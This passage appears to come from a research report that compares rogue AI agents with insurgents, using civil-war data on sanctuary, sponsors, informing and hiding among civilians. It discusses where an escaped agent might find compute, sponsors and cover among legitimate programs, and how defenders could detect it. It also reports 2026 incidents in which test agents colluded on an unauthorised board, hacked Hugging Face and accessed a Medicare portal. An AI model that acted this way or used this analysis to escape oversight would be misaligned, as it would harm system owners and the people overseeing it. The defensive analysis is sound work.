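| Ongoing | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Insurgents' share of wars with a winner | 3 of 16 (19%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 20 of 32 (62.5%) |

Insurgents with voluntary sanctuary were over three times as likely to win as those with none, and chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred samples. The study's text reports a smaller advantage, with 23 wins in 52 "clearly decided" conflicts for insurgents with either kind of sanctuary, but 14 of those 52 had mixed outcomes. If we include mixed outcomes in the total for every group, insurgents won 48 percent of finished wars with voluntary sanctuary, 30 percent with involuntary sanctuary and 14 percent with none.

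Only six of the wars with involuntary sanctuary had a winner, which is too few to show whether it helps, and the rate of 30 percent is slightly below the average of 36 percent for all finished insurgencies. Connable and Libicki conclude that involuntary sanctuary isn't critical to victory, and they suspect that voluntary sanctuary matters mainly as a sign that the host is giving other help too. Of the 14 insurgencies with involuntary sanctuary, five had no outside support and three had only a little. The table therefore can't separate the value of a safe place from the value of the weapons and money that a friendly host provides.

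The RAND study's summary states that insurgencies rarely survive or succeed without some kind of sanctuary. The data support the claim about success, but the claim about survival is doubtful. Eight of the 29 insurgencies without sanctuary were still being fought, compared with four of the 46 that were given it voluntarily. Some of the eight may have started recently, so we can't infer that insurgents last longer without sanctuary.

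The coding warrants caution because the researchers made subjective judgments about each case, usually knowing who had won. They also recorded the attitude of a host state, so the categories fit foreign refuges better than domestic ones, which Connable and Libicki think may be just as valuable. In Iraq, insurgents including the local branch of al-Qaeda controlled the city of Fallujah for much of 2004. The branch then operated from desert and rural hideouts in the surrounding province until American troops and tribal militias drove it out in 2007. Connable and Libicki link its defeat there to the loss of these hideouts, and doubt that losing access to Syria would have been enough to defeat it. Iraq was full of abandoned weapons, many insurgents were former soldiers, and they could build bombs in a garage, so they needed little from abroad.

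### Greece, 1945–49

The Greek Civil War is the usual example of an insurgency that collapsed when a neighbour closed its border. The Greek communists lost a struggle for power at the end of the Second World War and took up arms again in 1945. Yugoslavia and, to a lesser extent, Albania gave them refuge, weapons and training. Most of their supplies came through Yugoslavia, and the insurgency grew until the middle of 1948.

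In late 1947 the insurgents switched from fighting as guerrillas to fighting as light infantry, and began to hold ground in the mountains just inside Greece. The army attacked these positions throughout 1948 and took some of them. Each time, the defeated fighters slipped across the border, reorganised and came back to set up new positions. The army grew from about 90,000 soldiers in 1946 to almost 200,000 in 1949 and had substantial American aid, but it made little progress before 1949.

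In July 1949, Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, closed the border with Greece. He had broken with the Soviet Union, while the Greek communists had kept their ties to Moscow. Their remaining fighters retreated into Albania, which could not supply them on the scale Yugoslavia had, and the Greek Civil War ended that year.

Connable and Libicki name two other causes of the defeat. The insurgents chose to hold ground, which gave a larger and better-armed army the kind of battle it could win. The army had also improved under an aggressive new commander, and by the end it outnumbered the insurgents by about ten to one. Some historians also blame the communists' confused political programme.

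The army was already winning battles in the spring of 1949, before Tito closed the border, so the closure cannot explain why the insurgents began to lose. They had also lost battles in 1948, but had recovered each time because they could retreat to Yugoslavia. The closure removed that refuge and so probably turned a run of defeats into a final one. It might have achieved much less against fighters who had remained guerrillas and never needed artillery shells in bulk.

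In the 1980s, several Malay Muslim groups fighting the Thai government in southern Thailand formed a coalition. Thailand persuaded Malaysia to deny them sanctuary, and within a few years they were no longer a serious military force. But Thailand did little about the grievances behind the rebellion, and the rebellion broke out again around 2001. This time it was a loose movement of independent cells, made up of remnants of the old groups, other small groups and disaffected young people.

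### Does outside help explain weak-side victories?

*Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements*, a RAND study by Byman, Chalk and colleagues, finds that some forms of outside help can allow an insurgency to survive a fierce government offensive or a loss of popular support. The study ranks states as the most important source of safe havens, arms, training and direct military help. Emigrant communities rival states only as a source of money.

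*Beating Goliath* (Record, 2007) examines eleven insurgencies against great powers, from the American War of Independence onwards. Record concludes that outside assistance accompanied insurgent success more consistently than any other factor, though he also credits will and strategy. In Vietnam, his clearest case, China by his count sent the North 1.9 million small arms, 560 tanks and 160 aircraft between 1964 and 1975, and the Soviet Union sent aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. He argues that the North could not have fought the war as it did without this aid. Connable and Libicki agree that without it the North could have managed a low-level insurgency at best.

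Record chose his wars to explain why the weaker side won, which limits what they can prove. If most insurgents get foreign help, most winners will have had it even if it made no difference, so we also need to know how often losers had it. The RAND data include losers, and at first they seem to support Record strongly. The table below covers wars with a winner, and its first two rows separate insurgents whose state sponsors kept helping from those whose sponsors stopped.

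| Outside support | Insurgents won | Government won | Insurgents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a state, to the end | 19 | 3 | 86% |
| From a state, later withdrawn | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| From non-state sources only | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| None | 1 | 12 | 8% |

(The study's text gives a different record for unsupported insurgents, three wins in 18. They do worst either way.)

The gap between the first two rows is among the largest in the study, but part of it is probably there because sponsors abandon movements that are clearly losing. The withdrawal then looks like the cause of a defeat that was coming anyway. All the RAND study's findings are correlations, according to its summary, and its data on help for governments show how such correlations can mislead. Governments with foreign troops or air support won four of nine decided wars, while governments with no significant help won 22 of 39. The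 foreign troops may have done some harm, but governments also tend to ask for them when they are already in trouble. Greece is stronger evidence that withdrawal has a real effect, since Tito closed the border over a quarrel with Moscow that had nothing to do with who was winning.

Other data show no such pattern. Lawrence (2016), in *Third-Party Insurgencies*, sorted 83 conflicts, most of them insurgencies, by how much outside support the insurgents received. Insurgents who relied mainly on local resources won 7 of 18 decided conflicts. Those with some foreign support won 18 of 38, and those with considerable support won 5 of 14. Lawrence found no correlation between support and outcome in all 83 conflicts, in the 62 clear insurgencies, or in the 36 fought against an outside power.

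The two studies may disagree in large part because they measure different things. Lawrence recorded the amount of support, whereas the RAND researchers recorded whether a state gave any and whether it later stopped. The insurgencies Lawrence classed as locally based could also have had a little foreign help, while those in the lowest RAND category had none. If both studies are right, a small amount of steady support may help insurgents more than a large amount that later stops. Lawrence's figures do count against the simple view that more help means more victories, since 29 of the 42 conflicts that the counterinsurgents won were against insurgents with some or considerable outside support.

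The history of UNITA, an Angolan movement led by Jonas Savimbi, fits this reading. At least a dozen governments, including China, Egypt, South Africa and the United States, helped UNITA, and each later reduced or ended its help. China trained Savimbi and eleven others and sent a few weapons. In 1975, South Africa invaded Angola on UNITA's side, but the Soviet Union and Cuba gave UNITA's rival, the MPLA, tanks, aircraft and thousands of troops, and the MPLA kept the government. Dependence on sponsors also restricted what UNITA could attack. When it cut a railway in the 1960s, it blocked the trade of Zambia, one of its main backers.

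Arreguín-Toft's test of outside support bears on Record's claim less directly than it seems to. As an earlier section described, weak sides without such support were still about three times as likely to win opposite-approach contests as same-approach ones, so foreign aid alone cannot explain the apparent effect of strategy. But the test does not compare weak sides that had aid with those that had none, so aid might also raise the odds of winning, perhaps by a lot. The test covers only help short of combat, because his measure of strength already counts allies that sent troops. It also does not isolate the effect of sanctuary. He says guerrilla war requires a physical or political refuge, so the guerrillas who won without aid must still have had one.

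Record might be overstating the importance of foreign help, but he could still be right that few insurgents win a large war without it. Algeria complicates even this weaker claim. The RAND study cites him as saying that the Algerian insurgents were defeated mainly because France cut them off from aid, yet France still gave up the country. The insurgents' leaders and part of their army remained safe in Tunisia and Morocco, and the movement outlasted France's willingness to stay. Cutting fighters off from their supplies can therefore defeat them militarily without settling the political question.

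### Safe territory for an AI agent

For a rogue AI agent, the nearest thing to difficult terrain is hardware that nobody monitors. Organisations lose track of servers, and millions of people own computers they seldom inspect. Countries whose authorities do not cooperate with foreign investigators resemble a closed border. Defenders may know exactly where a machine is and still need the local police to seize it. (An agent that hides on machines the defenders do control has a different kind of protection, which the next section covers.)

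Distance matters less to an agent than to guerrillas. Taliban fighters had to walk or drive back into Afghanistan, whereas a program in a distant country can reach any connected computer within a second. But defenders can filter or block that traffic without sending anyone across a border. Cutting off a machine may prevent the agent from doing anything useful, even though it doesn't delete what is on the machine.

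An agent's needs also depend on whether it is running. A stored copy of its weights draws no power, so a sympathiser could preserve it on a hard drive. To act, the agent needs compute. Epoch AI's figures imply about 700 watts for each H100-equivalent, so an agent with 1,000 of them would need roughly 700 kilowatts, about as much electricity as several hundred American homes use. Smaller models need much less, but they are usually less capable. Safe territory may therefore be plentiful for a dormant copy but scarce for an active, capable agent.

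The Iraqi insurgents could make do with garages because their weapons were already in the country. An agent cannot expect to find idle AI processors so readily available. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute. Russia, Iran and North Korea, which are among the states least likely to help American investigators, also face American restrictions on buying advanced chips. Most of the hardware the agent wants would therefore be where the defenders are strongest. China is the main exception, because it has a large AI industry and cooperates with American police only to a limited extent.

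An agent inside its developer's systems has the opposite problem. It has good hardware, but its only sponsor is the developer, which doesn't know it is supporting a rogue agent and will stop once it finds out.

### What the record of criminal hosting shows

Criminals have already found safe territory on the internet, so their experience is some guide to what an agent could expect. They need servers to run fraudulent websites, store stolen data and control hacked computers, and ordinary hosting firms close such accounts after complaints. "Bulletproof" hosting firms promise to ignore complaints, or to warn the customer and help them move. Many operate from countries where the police take little interest in crimes against foreigners. In February 2025, for example, the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian hosting firm that had served a ransomware gang.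 Governments often use sanctions against these firms because they cannot make arrests.

In *Platforms in Everything*, Arman Noroozian and colleagues (2019) analysed the seized databases of MaxiDed, a bulletproof hosting firm that police had shut down. MaxiDed had owned little of what it sold. It acted as a marketplace for servers from hundreds of legitimate hosting companies, so no single supplier could have put it out of business. But its profit margins were very thin, and the researchers concluded that even a modest rise in costs might make such a firm unsustainable.

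Given this record, governments probably could not close every refuge quickly. Such firms have operated for two decades despite many police operations, which a later section describes, and many legitimate companies have supplied the machines without knowing who used them.

The record is less encouraging for an agent that needs large amounts of compute. A fraudulent website runs on a cheap server much like thousands of others. AI processors are expensive and scarce, and their owners watch closely who rents them and whether the bill is paid. A host with thin margins shelters criminals only because they pay, and most of those criminals seek nothing that would draw a major government's full attention. If governments began treating a rogue agent as a threat to national security, the host might decide that one customer was not worth the risk.

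### Who would shelter or pay for an agent?

In the RAND data, insurgents did well when hosts chose to shelter them, and less clearly so when hosts merely failed to keep them out. An essay in Small Wars Journal makes much the same distinction between active support, which a neighbour gives on purpose, and passive support, which it cannot prevent. For an AI agent, forgotten servers and careless hosting firms are at best passive support. To get the kind of help associated with insurgent victories, the agent would need a sponsor who knew what it was.

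Such a sponsor could not direct the agent, because an agent that follows a sponsor's orders is not rogue. The sponsor would provide machines, money or protection without authorising what the agent did with them. Insurgents often have sponsors like this, who share their enemy but have not agreed on a plan with them.

Individual sympathisers are the easiest supporters to imagine. They might believe that an AI system deserves to survive, or they might have been deceived. They could store a copy of the agent or rent a few machines for it, but few could pay for a thousand H100s. Criminals could have more money and would expect a return on it. They might tolerate an agent that earned them an income and left them alone, and they could cut off its machines if it stopped doing either.

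A state could offer an agent the most support, including electricity, legal protection and perhaps its own chips, and it might welcome the damage the agent did to a rival. Lawrence points out that an insurgency's sponsor may only want to disrupt an opponent or force concessions from it, rather than win. A government with that aim could help an agent without giving it anything. It could respond slowly to requests for help finding the agent, or claim that it had found nothing.

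Knowingly sheltering an agent is much riskier than sheltering rebels. Rebels who fight across a border usually have little reason to attack their host, although some do. Jordan drove out the Palestinian armed groups in 1970–71 after they became a threat to its monarchy. Distance and shared interests would protect an agent's host less, because its banks and ministries use the same kinds of computers as its rival's. The host would also be trusting a system that had already escaped somebody's control.

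A state that controls the machines on which a rogue agent runs can copy its weights, study them and try to train a version that follows orders. Sponsors of guerrillas, such as Yugoslavia in the Greek civil war, had no comparable option. Most governments would probably prefer this to leaving the agent free, and the agent would have little to bargain with. The more plausible danger is that a state wrongly believes it has gained control. It would then give the agent everything a willing sponsor provides while thinking it was running its own program.

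For these reasons, a state seems less likely to willingly shelter an agent than to shelter an insurgency, and the 62.5 percent win rate is a poor guide to the agent's chances. This argument depends on governments recognising the danger and being able to tell what is running in their data centres. Neither is certain, and rival governments could easily suspect each other of sheltering an agent that neither had found.

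### How far governments have agreed to cooperate

Investigators have some legal means of following an intruder across borders. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, in force since 2004, requires its members to help one another preserve and hand over computer evidence, and to run a 24-hour contact point. Russia and China have not joined. The United Nations has adopted another cybercrime convention, first proposed by Russia, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and takes effect after forty states have ratified it. Diplomats wrote both treaties with human criminals in mind, but an agent that broke into computers would leave much the same evidence and victims.

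The United States and China took a first step on AI in September 2026. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

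Such a channel could matter a good deal, because these two countries have most of the hardware on which a capable agent could run. If one government warned the other that an agent had copies on the other's territory, the government that was warned could search before the agent moved or made more copies. But it would not be obliged to act on the warning, and it would have to decide whether to believe a rival and whether to admit what it found. Tito closed his border because the insurgents' presence no longer suited him, and a government asked to shut down an agent would probably also consider its own interests first.

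## Hiding among civilians and ordinary users

Many insurgents live in towns and villages that their opponent governs. They dress like everyone else, and survive because the soldiers who could easily arrest or kill them don't know who they are. The strong side can't use much of its force until it learns the insurgents' names and addresses, and the civilians who have this information may choose not to share it.

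An AI agent could be equally hard to distinguish from the legitimate software around it. Research on civil wars helps show how much this would protect the agent, because it explains when civilians betray hidden fighters and what happens when an army strikes without knowing who the fighters are.

### Enough force, but no target

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas (2006) calls this the identification problem and uses it to explain why incumbents struggle to defeat insurgents with far fewer resources. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam in 1966–68 made any contact with the enemy. In 1965, Peru spent more than $10 million to defeat about a hundred poorly armed guerrillas, or over $100,000 each. Britain's domestic intelligence service revealed in 1993 that it was spending 44 percent of its budget on the IRA, which had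 around 600 fighters and an estimated £5 million. The service's total budget was secret but ran to hundreds of millions of pounds.

Blending in does not protect insurgents from people who already know them. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more members to betrayal from within than to the Germans' own efforts. By 1983, the communist government in Afghanistan had placed 1,300 agents inside insurgent units.

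Kalyvas doubts that anyone can infer people's loyalties from their behaviour in a civil war, so civilians who stay silent may not support the insurgents. In the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, a farmer might attend a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The Viet Cong could then report that 90 percent of the villagers actively supported the revolution, while the village chief reported that over 95 percent had voted, almost all for anti-communist candidates. Kalyvas therefore assumes little about what civilians want and focuses his theory on what they can safely do.

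### Why control matters more than sympathy

Each side in a civil war wants civilians to help it and to stop helping its opponent. Threats achieve this only if people can avoid punishment by changing their behaviour. If soldiers burn a village whether or not its inhabitants fed the guerrillas, no one there gains anything by refusing to feed them, and some will be safer joining them. Punishing only those who helped the guerrillas gives people a reason to comply, but it requires knowing who they are, and most of that information comes from their neighbours.

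Neighbours have many motives for informing, including politics, money and private grudges. Kalyvas argues that fear restrains them more than loyalty does. The relatives of someone who is arrested or killed can usually guess who informed, and they can take revenge by denouncing the informer to the other side. People will therefore give information only to a group that can protect them, generally the one that controls the area.

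From this he predicts where violence will occur. He divides territory into five zones, from full government control through three contested zones to full insurgent control. He expects a group to use selective force most where it has mostly but not completely taken control, since some people there still help its opponent and others feel safe enough to report them. In evenly contested places, he expects little selective violence, because both sides badly want names but informers are too exposed to provide them. Where a group has almost no control, it gets no names, and any force it uses will be indiscriminate.

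Kalyvas tested these predictions in Greece and later in Vietnam, where he used the American military's ratings of who controlled each hamlet. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2012) reports that the Viet Cong killed selectively much more often in hamlets they mostly controlled than in any others. American and South Vietnamese forces bombed and shelled hamlets most heavily where the Viet Cong had complete control.

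Selective force is often inaccurate. An American officer in Iraq complained that only one in a hundred tips from Iraqi intelligence had worked out. British officials concluded in 1921 that all but one of the people the IRA had killed as informers had given them no information, but that the killings still deterred informing. Kalyvas explains that informing is secret, so people could not check whether a victim was guilty. They tended to assume that the IRA had its reasons, and they became more careful.

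Later studies show that a powerful side can sometimes get information without the protection that Kalyvas considers necessary. In the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, paramilitaries killed selectively even in neighbourhoods that rebels largely controlled, because guerrillas who had changed sides told them whom to look for. Israel also used selective force in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled, which researchers attribute to its huge advantage in power. Kalyvas now accepts that information need not come mainly from civilian denunciations. This matters for the comparison with AI, because defenders against a rogue agent have sources of information that no village could offer.

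### A game with three players

Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, treat insurgency as a game between a government, a rebel group and a community that may inform on the rebels. The community starts with some leaning towards rebel rule, *n*, which only it knows. The government then chooses how many public services to provide, *g*, and how much effort to put into fighting the rebels, *m*. At the same time, the rebels choose a level of violence against the government, *v*. The community observes these choices and decides how much to tell the government, *i*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability that the government controls the area is

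h(m) × i,

where h(m) rises from 0 towards 1 as the government makes more effort. Because the two terms are multiplied, troops without information achieve nothing, and neither does information without troops.

If the government wins control, the community enjoys its services but dislikes being governed by it, so its position improves by g − n. If the rebels win control, the community loses *v*, because fighting harms bystanders too. It therefore prefers government control, and tells everything it knows, when g − n is greater than −v, or

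n < g + v.

Otherwise it tells nothing. The government doesn't know *n*, but if every value between a lowest leaning L and a highest leaning H is equally likely, the government's chance of control is

h(m) × (g + v − L) ÷ (H − L).

Suppose that leanings range from 0 to 10, services are worth 2, rebel violence does 3 worth of harm to the community, and h(m) is 0.8. The community informs with probability 5/10, and the government gains control with probability 0.4. If the government raises services from 2 to 4, the probability of informing rises to 7/10 and the probability of control to 0.56. The same happens if services stay at 2 and the rebels raise their violence from 3 to 5. In this model, a more violent campaign does more damage when it succeeds, but it also makes the community more likely to inform on the rebels. The government provides services even if it cares nothing for the community's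 welfare, because services make the community more likely to inform.

Berman and colleagues tested the model with data on violence and reconstruction spending in Iraq's 104 districts from 2004 to 2008. They concentrated on $2.9 billion for small local projects, most of which American commanders allocated. Districts that received more money generally had more violence, as we would expect if commanders spent most where they had the most trouble. After allowing for this, the researchers found that the spending reduced violence, with larger effects for small projects and from 2007 onwards. The United States sent additional troops to Iraq in 2007, so the timing fits the model, in which services and military effort strengthen each other.

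The model's most questionable assumption is that informers remain anonymous and rebels do not punish them. The villagers Kalyvas studied had no such security. In one Greek village, so many people recognised the hooded informer who accompanied the Germans that he took his hood off. If rebels can identify and kill informers, better services may not be enough to make people talk. The two accounts are still compatible, because services could affect whether people want to inform, while control over the area determines whether they dare to.

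### Armies that lost contact with the population

If information decides these wars, armies that meet more civilians should do better. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) uses this idea to explain why incumbents have become less successful. In its data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, great powers won nearly 81 percent of their wars before the First World War and 40 percent afterwards. For other states, the share fell from 80 to 33 percent. These figures count draws as failures to win.

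Nineteenth-century soldiers bought, requisitioned or stole food from local people, often brutally, and in the process they learned who was who. Modern armies bring their fuel and ammunition from elsewhere and travel in vehicles, and more of their soldiers maintain equipment. Lyall and Wilson argue that such armies know too little about the population to use force selectively.

To test this, they divided the number of soldiers in each army by its number of armoured vehicles the year before the war. Among 167 wars since 1918, the estimated probability of victory was 50 percent lower for the most mechanised quarter of armies than for the least mechanised quarter (95 percent confidence interval: 7 to 89 percent). For wars since 1945, it was 61 percent lower (3 to 116 percent). A probability can't fall by more than 100 percent, so these results are better evidence of the effect's direction than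 of its size.

Lyall and Wilson's win rate for incumbents in recent wars is also far below the 66 percent that Balcells and Kalyvas found for guerrilla civil wars since 1944. The samples probably explain part of the gap, because Lyall and Wilson include wars in which the incumbent was a foreign occupier, such as Britain in Aden, and occupiers did much worse. Heavily mechanised armies often belong to states that fight abroad. Lyall and Wilson adjusted for occupation and for outside support, which was even more strongly associated with defeat than mechanisation was. But a comparison across countries cannot rule out every other difference between armies with tanks and armies without them.

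Van Wie and his co-author Jacob Walden examined the question more closely using the rotation of American and British units through Iraq. They conclude that how commanders use their forces matters, as well as how mechanised those forces are. This seems right, since commanders can order soldiers to get out of their vehicles and talk to people.

### When force falls on everyone

A government that can't identify the insurgents may attack a whole area instead. In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, Kalyvas argues that governments do this because indiscriminate force takes far fewer resources than selective force, even though it often backfires. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) compared control of individual hamlets at several points in time and found that bombing did backfire, shifting control towards the Viet Cong.

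The Americans bombed places where the Viet Cong were already strong, which makes the effect of the bombing hard to isolate. Kocher and colleagues dealt with this partly by matching bombed hamlets with similar ones that escaped. Dell and Querubin used a quirk of the algorithm that helped the American military choose targets, which was that it rounded its scores. Two hamlets with almost identical scores could fall on opposite sides of a rounding threshold and face different amounts of bombing, for no reason connected with the hamlets themselves. Dell and Querubin also found that bombing strengthened the insurgents militarily and politically, and that it weakened local government.

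These results contradict Arreguín-Toft's prediction that barbarism should defeat guerrillas quickly, but they don't show how the damage occurred. Bombing could have made people angry, killed local officials or driven villagers to seek protection from the Viet Cong.

Data from Iraq provide more direct evidence about informing. In *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro (2012) combined weekly records of 168,730 insurgent attacks with reports of civilian deaths in Iraq's 104 districts between 2004 and 2009. They reasoned that the number of bystanders killed in a given week depends largely on chance, such as who is near a window when a bomb goes off. The number of attacks in a district was strongly correlated from one week to the next (0.95), but the number of civilians killed by American and allied forces was almost uncorrelated (0.04), so these deaths could serve as something close to a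 natural experiment.

Insurgent attacks rose the week after American and allied forces killed more civilians than they had the week before, and fell the week after insurgents did. Both effects were small. Ten more civilians killed by insurgents predicted about 0.17 fewer attacks per 100,000 people, and ten more killed by American and allied forces predicted about 0.03 more attacks. The whole statistical model explained only 0.2 percent of the weekly variation. In Condra and Shapiro's 2010 draft, the effects lasted less than four weeks and were statistically clear only in districts with a mix of ethnic and religious groups, where people's loyalties may have been less fixed.

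Condra and Shapiro had to infer from the attacks that civilians were changing what they told soldiers. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) checked this against declassified records of tips. As the theory predicts, American and allied forces received fewer tips after they accidentally killed civilians and more after insurgents did.

Chechnya is the main exception. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) pairs villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it did not shell. Insurgent attacks fell 24 percent in the shelled villages relative to the others. Russian gunners fired much of this artillery at irregular times and places to harass the enemy, so Lyall treats the choice of village as close to random. A critic on the blog Duck of Minerva doubts that any army's fire is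 truly random. If the gunners avoided certain villages for reasons that also affected later attacks, the comparison would be biased.

The result may still be right. Kalyvas expects indiscriminate force to backfire only if its victims can get protection from the other side, and Chechen rebels had much less to offer than the Viet Cong. The amount of force may also matter. According to Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace, Part II*, a study of Chechnya by the political scientist Yuri Zhukov covered over 35,000 acts of government violence and suggested that moderate repression was the worst choice, because it angered people but left the rebels strong enough to respond. A fall in attacks from one village also doesn't prove that the insurgency weakened, because the fighters could have moved elsewhere.

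### An agent among ordinary programs

Almost every large organisation runs thousands of automated programs that copy files, exchange messages and start other programs, mostly without anyone watching. Many of these programs are now AI agents doing authorised work. A rogue agent's activity could look much the same. If it is a copy of a widely used model, even its weights would be identical to those of obedient copies. Defenders could easily stop the rogue agent once they had identified it.

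False alarms would make the search harder. Suppose a company runs a million automated programs, ten of which belong to a rogue agent, and its monitoring system flags 99 percent of rogue programs and 1 percent of innocent ones. The system would flag about ten rogue programs and 10,000 innocent ones. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct, compared with about one in a hundred of the tips the American officer received in Iraq.

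But defenders can tolerate far more mistakes with software than soldiers can with people. They can pause a suspicious program, inspect it and restart it if it turns out to be harmless, perhaps with only a short delay, so they can act on weak evidence. They do lose one advantage the IRA had, because force against people can deter others even when it hits the wrong target. Pausing the wrong program does not make other machines less likely to run the agent, so defenders eventually have to find the right one.

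The nearest equivalent of bombing a village is shutting down a whole data centre or network to stop an agent somewhere inside it. (A later section covers shutdowns as a defence.) This would also harm the hospitals, shops and banks that share the system. Some bombed villagers helped the Viet Cong, but these organisations probably wouldn't help the agent, because it could offer them little protection. They might, however, not report their next suspicion to the authorities, for fear of another shutdown. The fall in tips in Iraq is therefore a better guide to what defenders would lose than the shift of control in Vietnam.

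### Would anyone report it?

The owners of the machines where an agent hides decide whether to report it, and most would have good reasons to do so. An intruder uses electricity and processing time that the owner pays for, and it may read or damage private data. In the notation of Berman and colleagues, the owner's *n* is usually zero or negative. The condition n < g + v then holds even if the government offers nothing for the information and the agent does very little harm.

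The main obstacle is that owners may not know an agent is there. In insurgencies, by contrast, Kalyvas thinks civilians usually know who the fighters are and choose not to tell. An agent that stays quiet could go unnoticed by the owner for longer, but it would achieve less. If it used more processing power or interfered with the owner's business, it would be more likely to be noticed, just as violent rebels in the model are more likely to be turned in.

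Some owners who find an intruder still have reasons to keep quiet. A company that admits to a break-in may lose customers, face lawsuits or have to explain itself to regulators. These risks discourage reporting in the same way as sympathy for the rebels, even in a company with no sympathy for the agent. Governments can offset them by offering repair help or legal protection to those who report promptly, which is equivalent to providing public services in the model. An AI developer may have the most to lose by reporting a rogue agent, and it is also the organisation most likely to know about one.

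An agent might try to discourage reports by threatening to destroy or publish data. Ransomware gangs make similar threats, and some victims pay. But villagers keep quiet because they fear insurgents will learn who informed. A company can call the police from a phone the agent doesn't control, and the agent may lose its access before it can retaliate. Reporting an agent is therefore closer to giving the anonymous tips that Berman and colleagues study than to making the dangerous denunciations that Kalyvas describes.

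Defenders also have information that does not depend on people being willing to talk. Computers record who logs in, which programs run and where data goes, and electricity meters and bills indicate how much processing takes place. A guerrilla who swaps his gun for a hoe may leave no trace of what he did that morning, but an agent usually leaves some. These records are useful only if someone keeps and examines them. An organisation that hands its routine work to AI agents may also lose the employees who would have noticed something odd, much as mechanised armies lost contact with villagers.

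### How long human intruders have stayed hidden

The longest known intrusions give some idea of how long skilled intruders can keep access to a network. Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers that the American government links to the Chinese state, entered the computer systems of American communications, energy, transport and water companies. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies reported in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. According to the security company Dragos, the group spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts.

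Salt Typhoon, another group that American officials link to China, broke into telephone and internet companies. The break-ins became public in the autumn of 2024, and by December the White House had counted nine American companies among the victims. In August 2025, a joint advisory from the United States and its allies traced related activity back to at least 2021. Some of the world's largest telecommunications companies, with professional security teams, had therefore failed to expel or even notice the intruders for about three years. China denies involvement in both campaigns.

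These are extreme cases, and most intruders do not last nearly as long. In the intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2024, the median time from start to discovery was 11 days, according to its report *M-Trends 2025*. That figure is low partly because ransomware gangs announce themselves when they demand money, and it leaves out intrusions that no one has discovered. We can infer that staying hidden for years is possible, but not how likely it is.

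Hiding would be harder for an agent that needed much compute than it was for these groups. The hackers worked from offices elsewhere and needed only access to their victims' networks. An agent running on its victims' machines would also have to use scarce AI processors. Volt Typhoon's years undetected are therefore more relevant to a dormant copy, or to a small program that gives an agent access, than to an agent actively running on a thousand H100s.

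### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents carried out a large attack without their developer's knowledge. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that agents running on its own computers had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them.

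METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

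The messages were recoverable, since METR could count them afterwards, but no one at OpenAI recognised what was happening in time. This problem is probably easier to fix than the one armies faced in Vietnam, where the information often existed only in villagers' heads. The American army could not order villagers to share what they knew, but OpenAI could assign more people or software to read the records of its own systems.

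A quieter incident took longer to discover. In June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme for older people, but OpenAI learned of it only in August, between one and three months later. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they are consistent with intruders being reported sooner when they do obvious damage.

Neither incident shows that an AI agent can survive independently. The agents ran throughout on OpenAI's machines, which OpenAI paid to power and could switch off. They never had to find hardware or money, or keep running after their host tried to stop them. The motive METR describes also doesn't imply that they would have resisted being stopped, which is part of what makes an agent rogue. The incidents do reveal gaps in detection at one of the companies best placed to notice such behaviour. An agent that wanted to leave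 its developer's systems could have used the same gaps, and a few days might have been enough.

The Hugging Face attack also complicates the claim that nothing inside a computer network chooses sides. Developers increasingly use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, because people cannot read all the records. These monitors are much like civilians who know what the insurgents are doing. In July, more than half of the agents joined the attack, which no one had authorised. They were taking a hacking test, and none had the job of reporting the others, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how a monitor would act. But it gives developers a reason to test whether a monitor will report another copy of the same model before relying on it.

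## Equations for fighting an enemy that is hard to find

Military analysts use equations to estimate how many extra troops a government needs when it can't see its enemy. The equations describe attrition, the rate at which two forces destroy each other. The best-known ones date from 1916, when the British engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled the air combat of the First World War. These equations are more useful for comparing the value of concealment with the value of greater numbers than for predicting who will win a war, because few wars last until one side has no fighters left.

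### When both sides can see their targets

Let *G* be the number of government troops and *I* the number of insurgents. Each insurgent puts *a* soldiers out of action per day, and each soldier puts *b* insurgents out of action. If everyone can always see an opponent to aim at, then

dG/dt = −aI

dI/dt = −bG

where dG/dt and dI/dt are the rates at which the two forces change. Both forces shrink during the battle, but the quantity bG² − aI² stays the same. The side with the larger product of effectiveness and squared numbers therefore wins, which is why analysts call this the square law.

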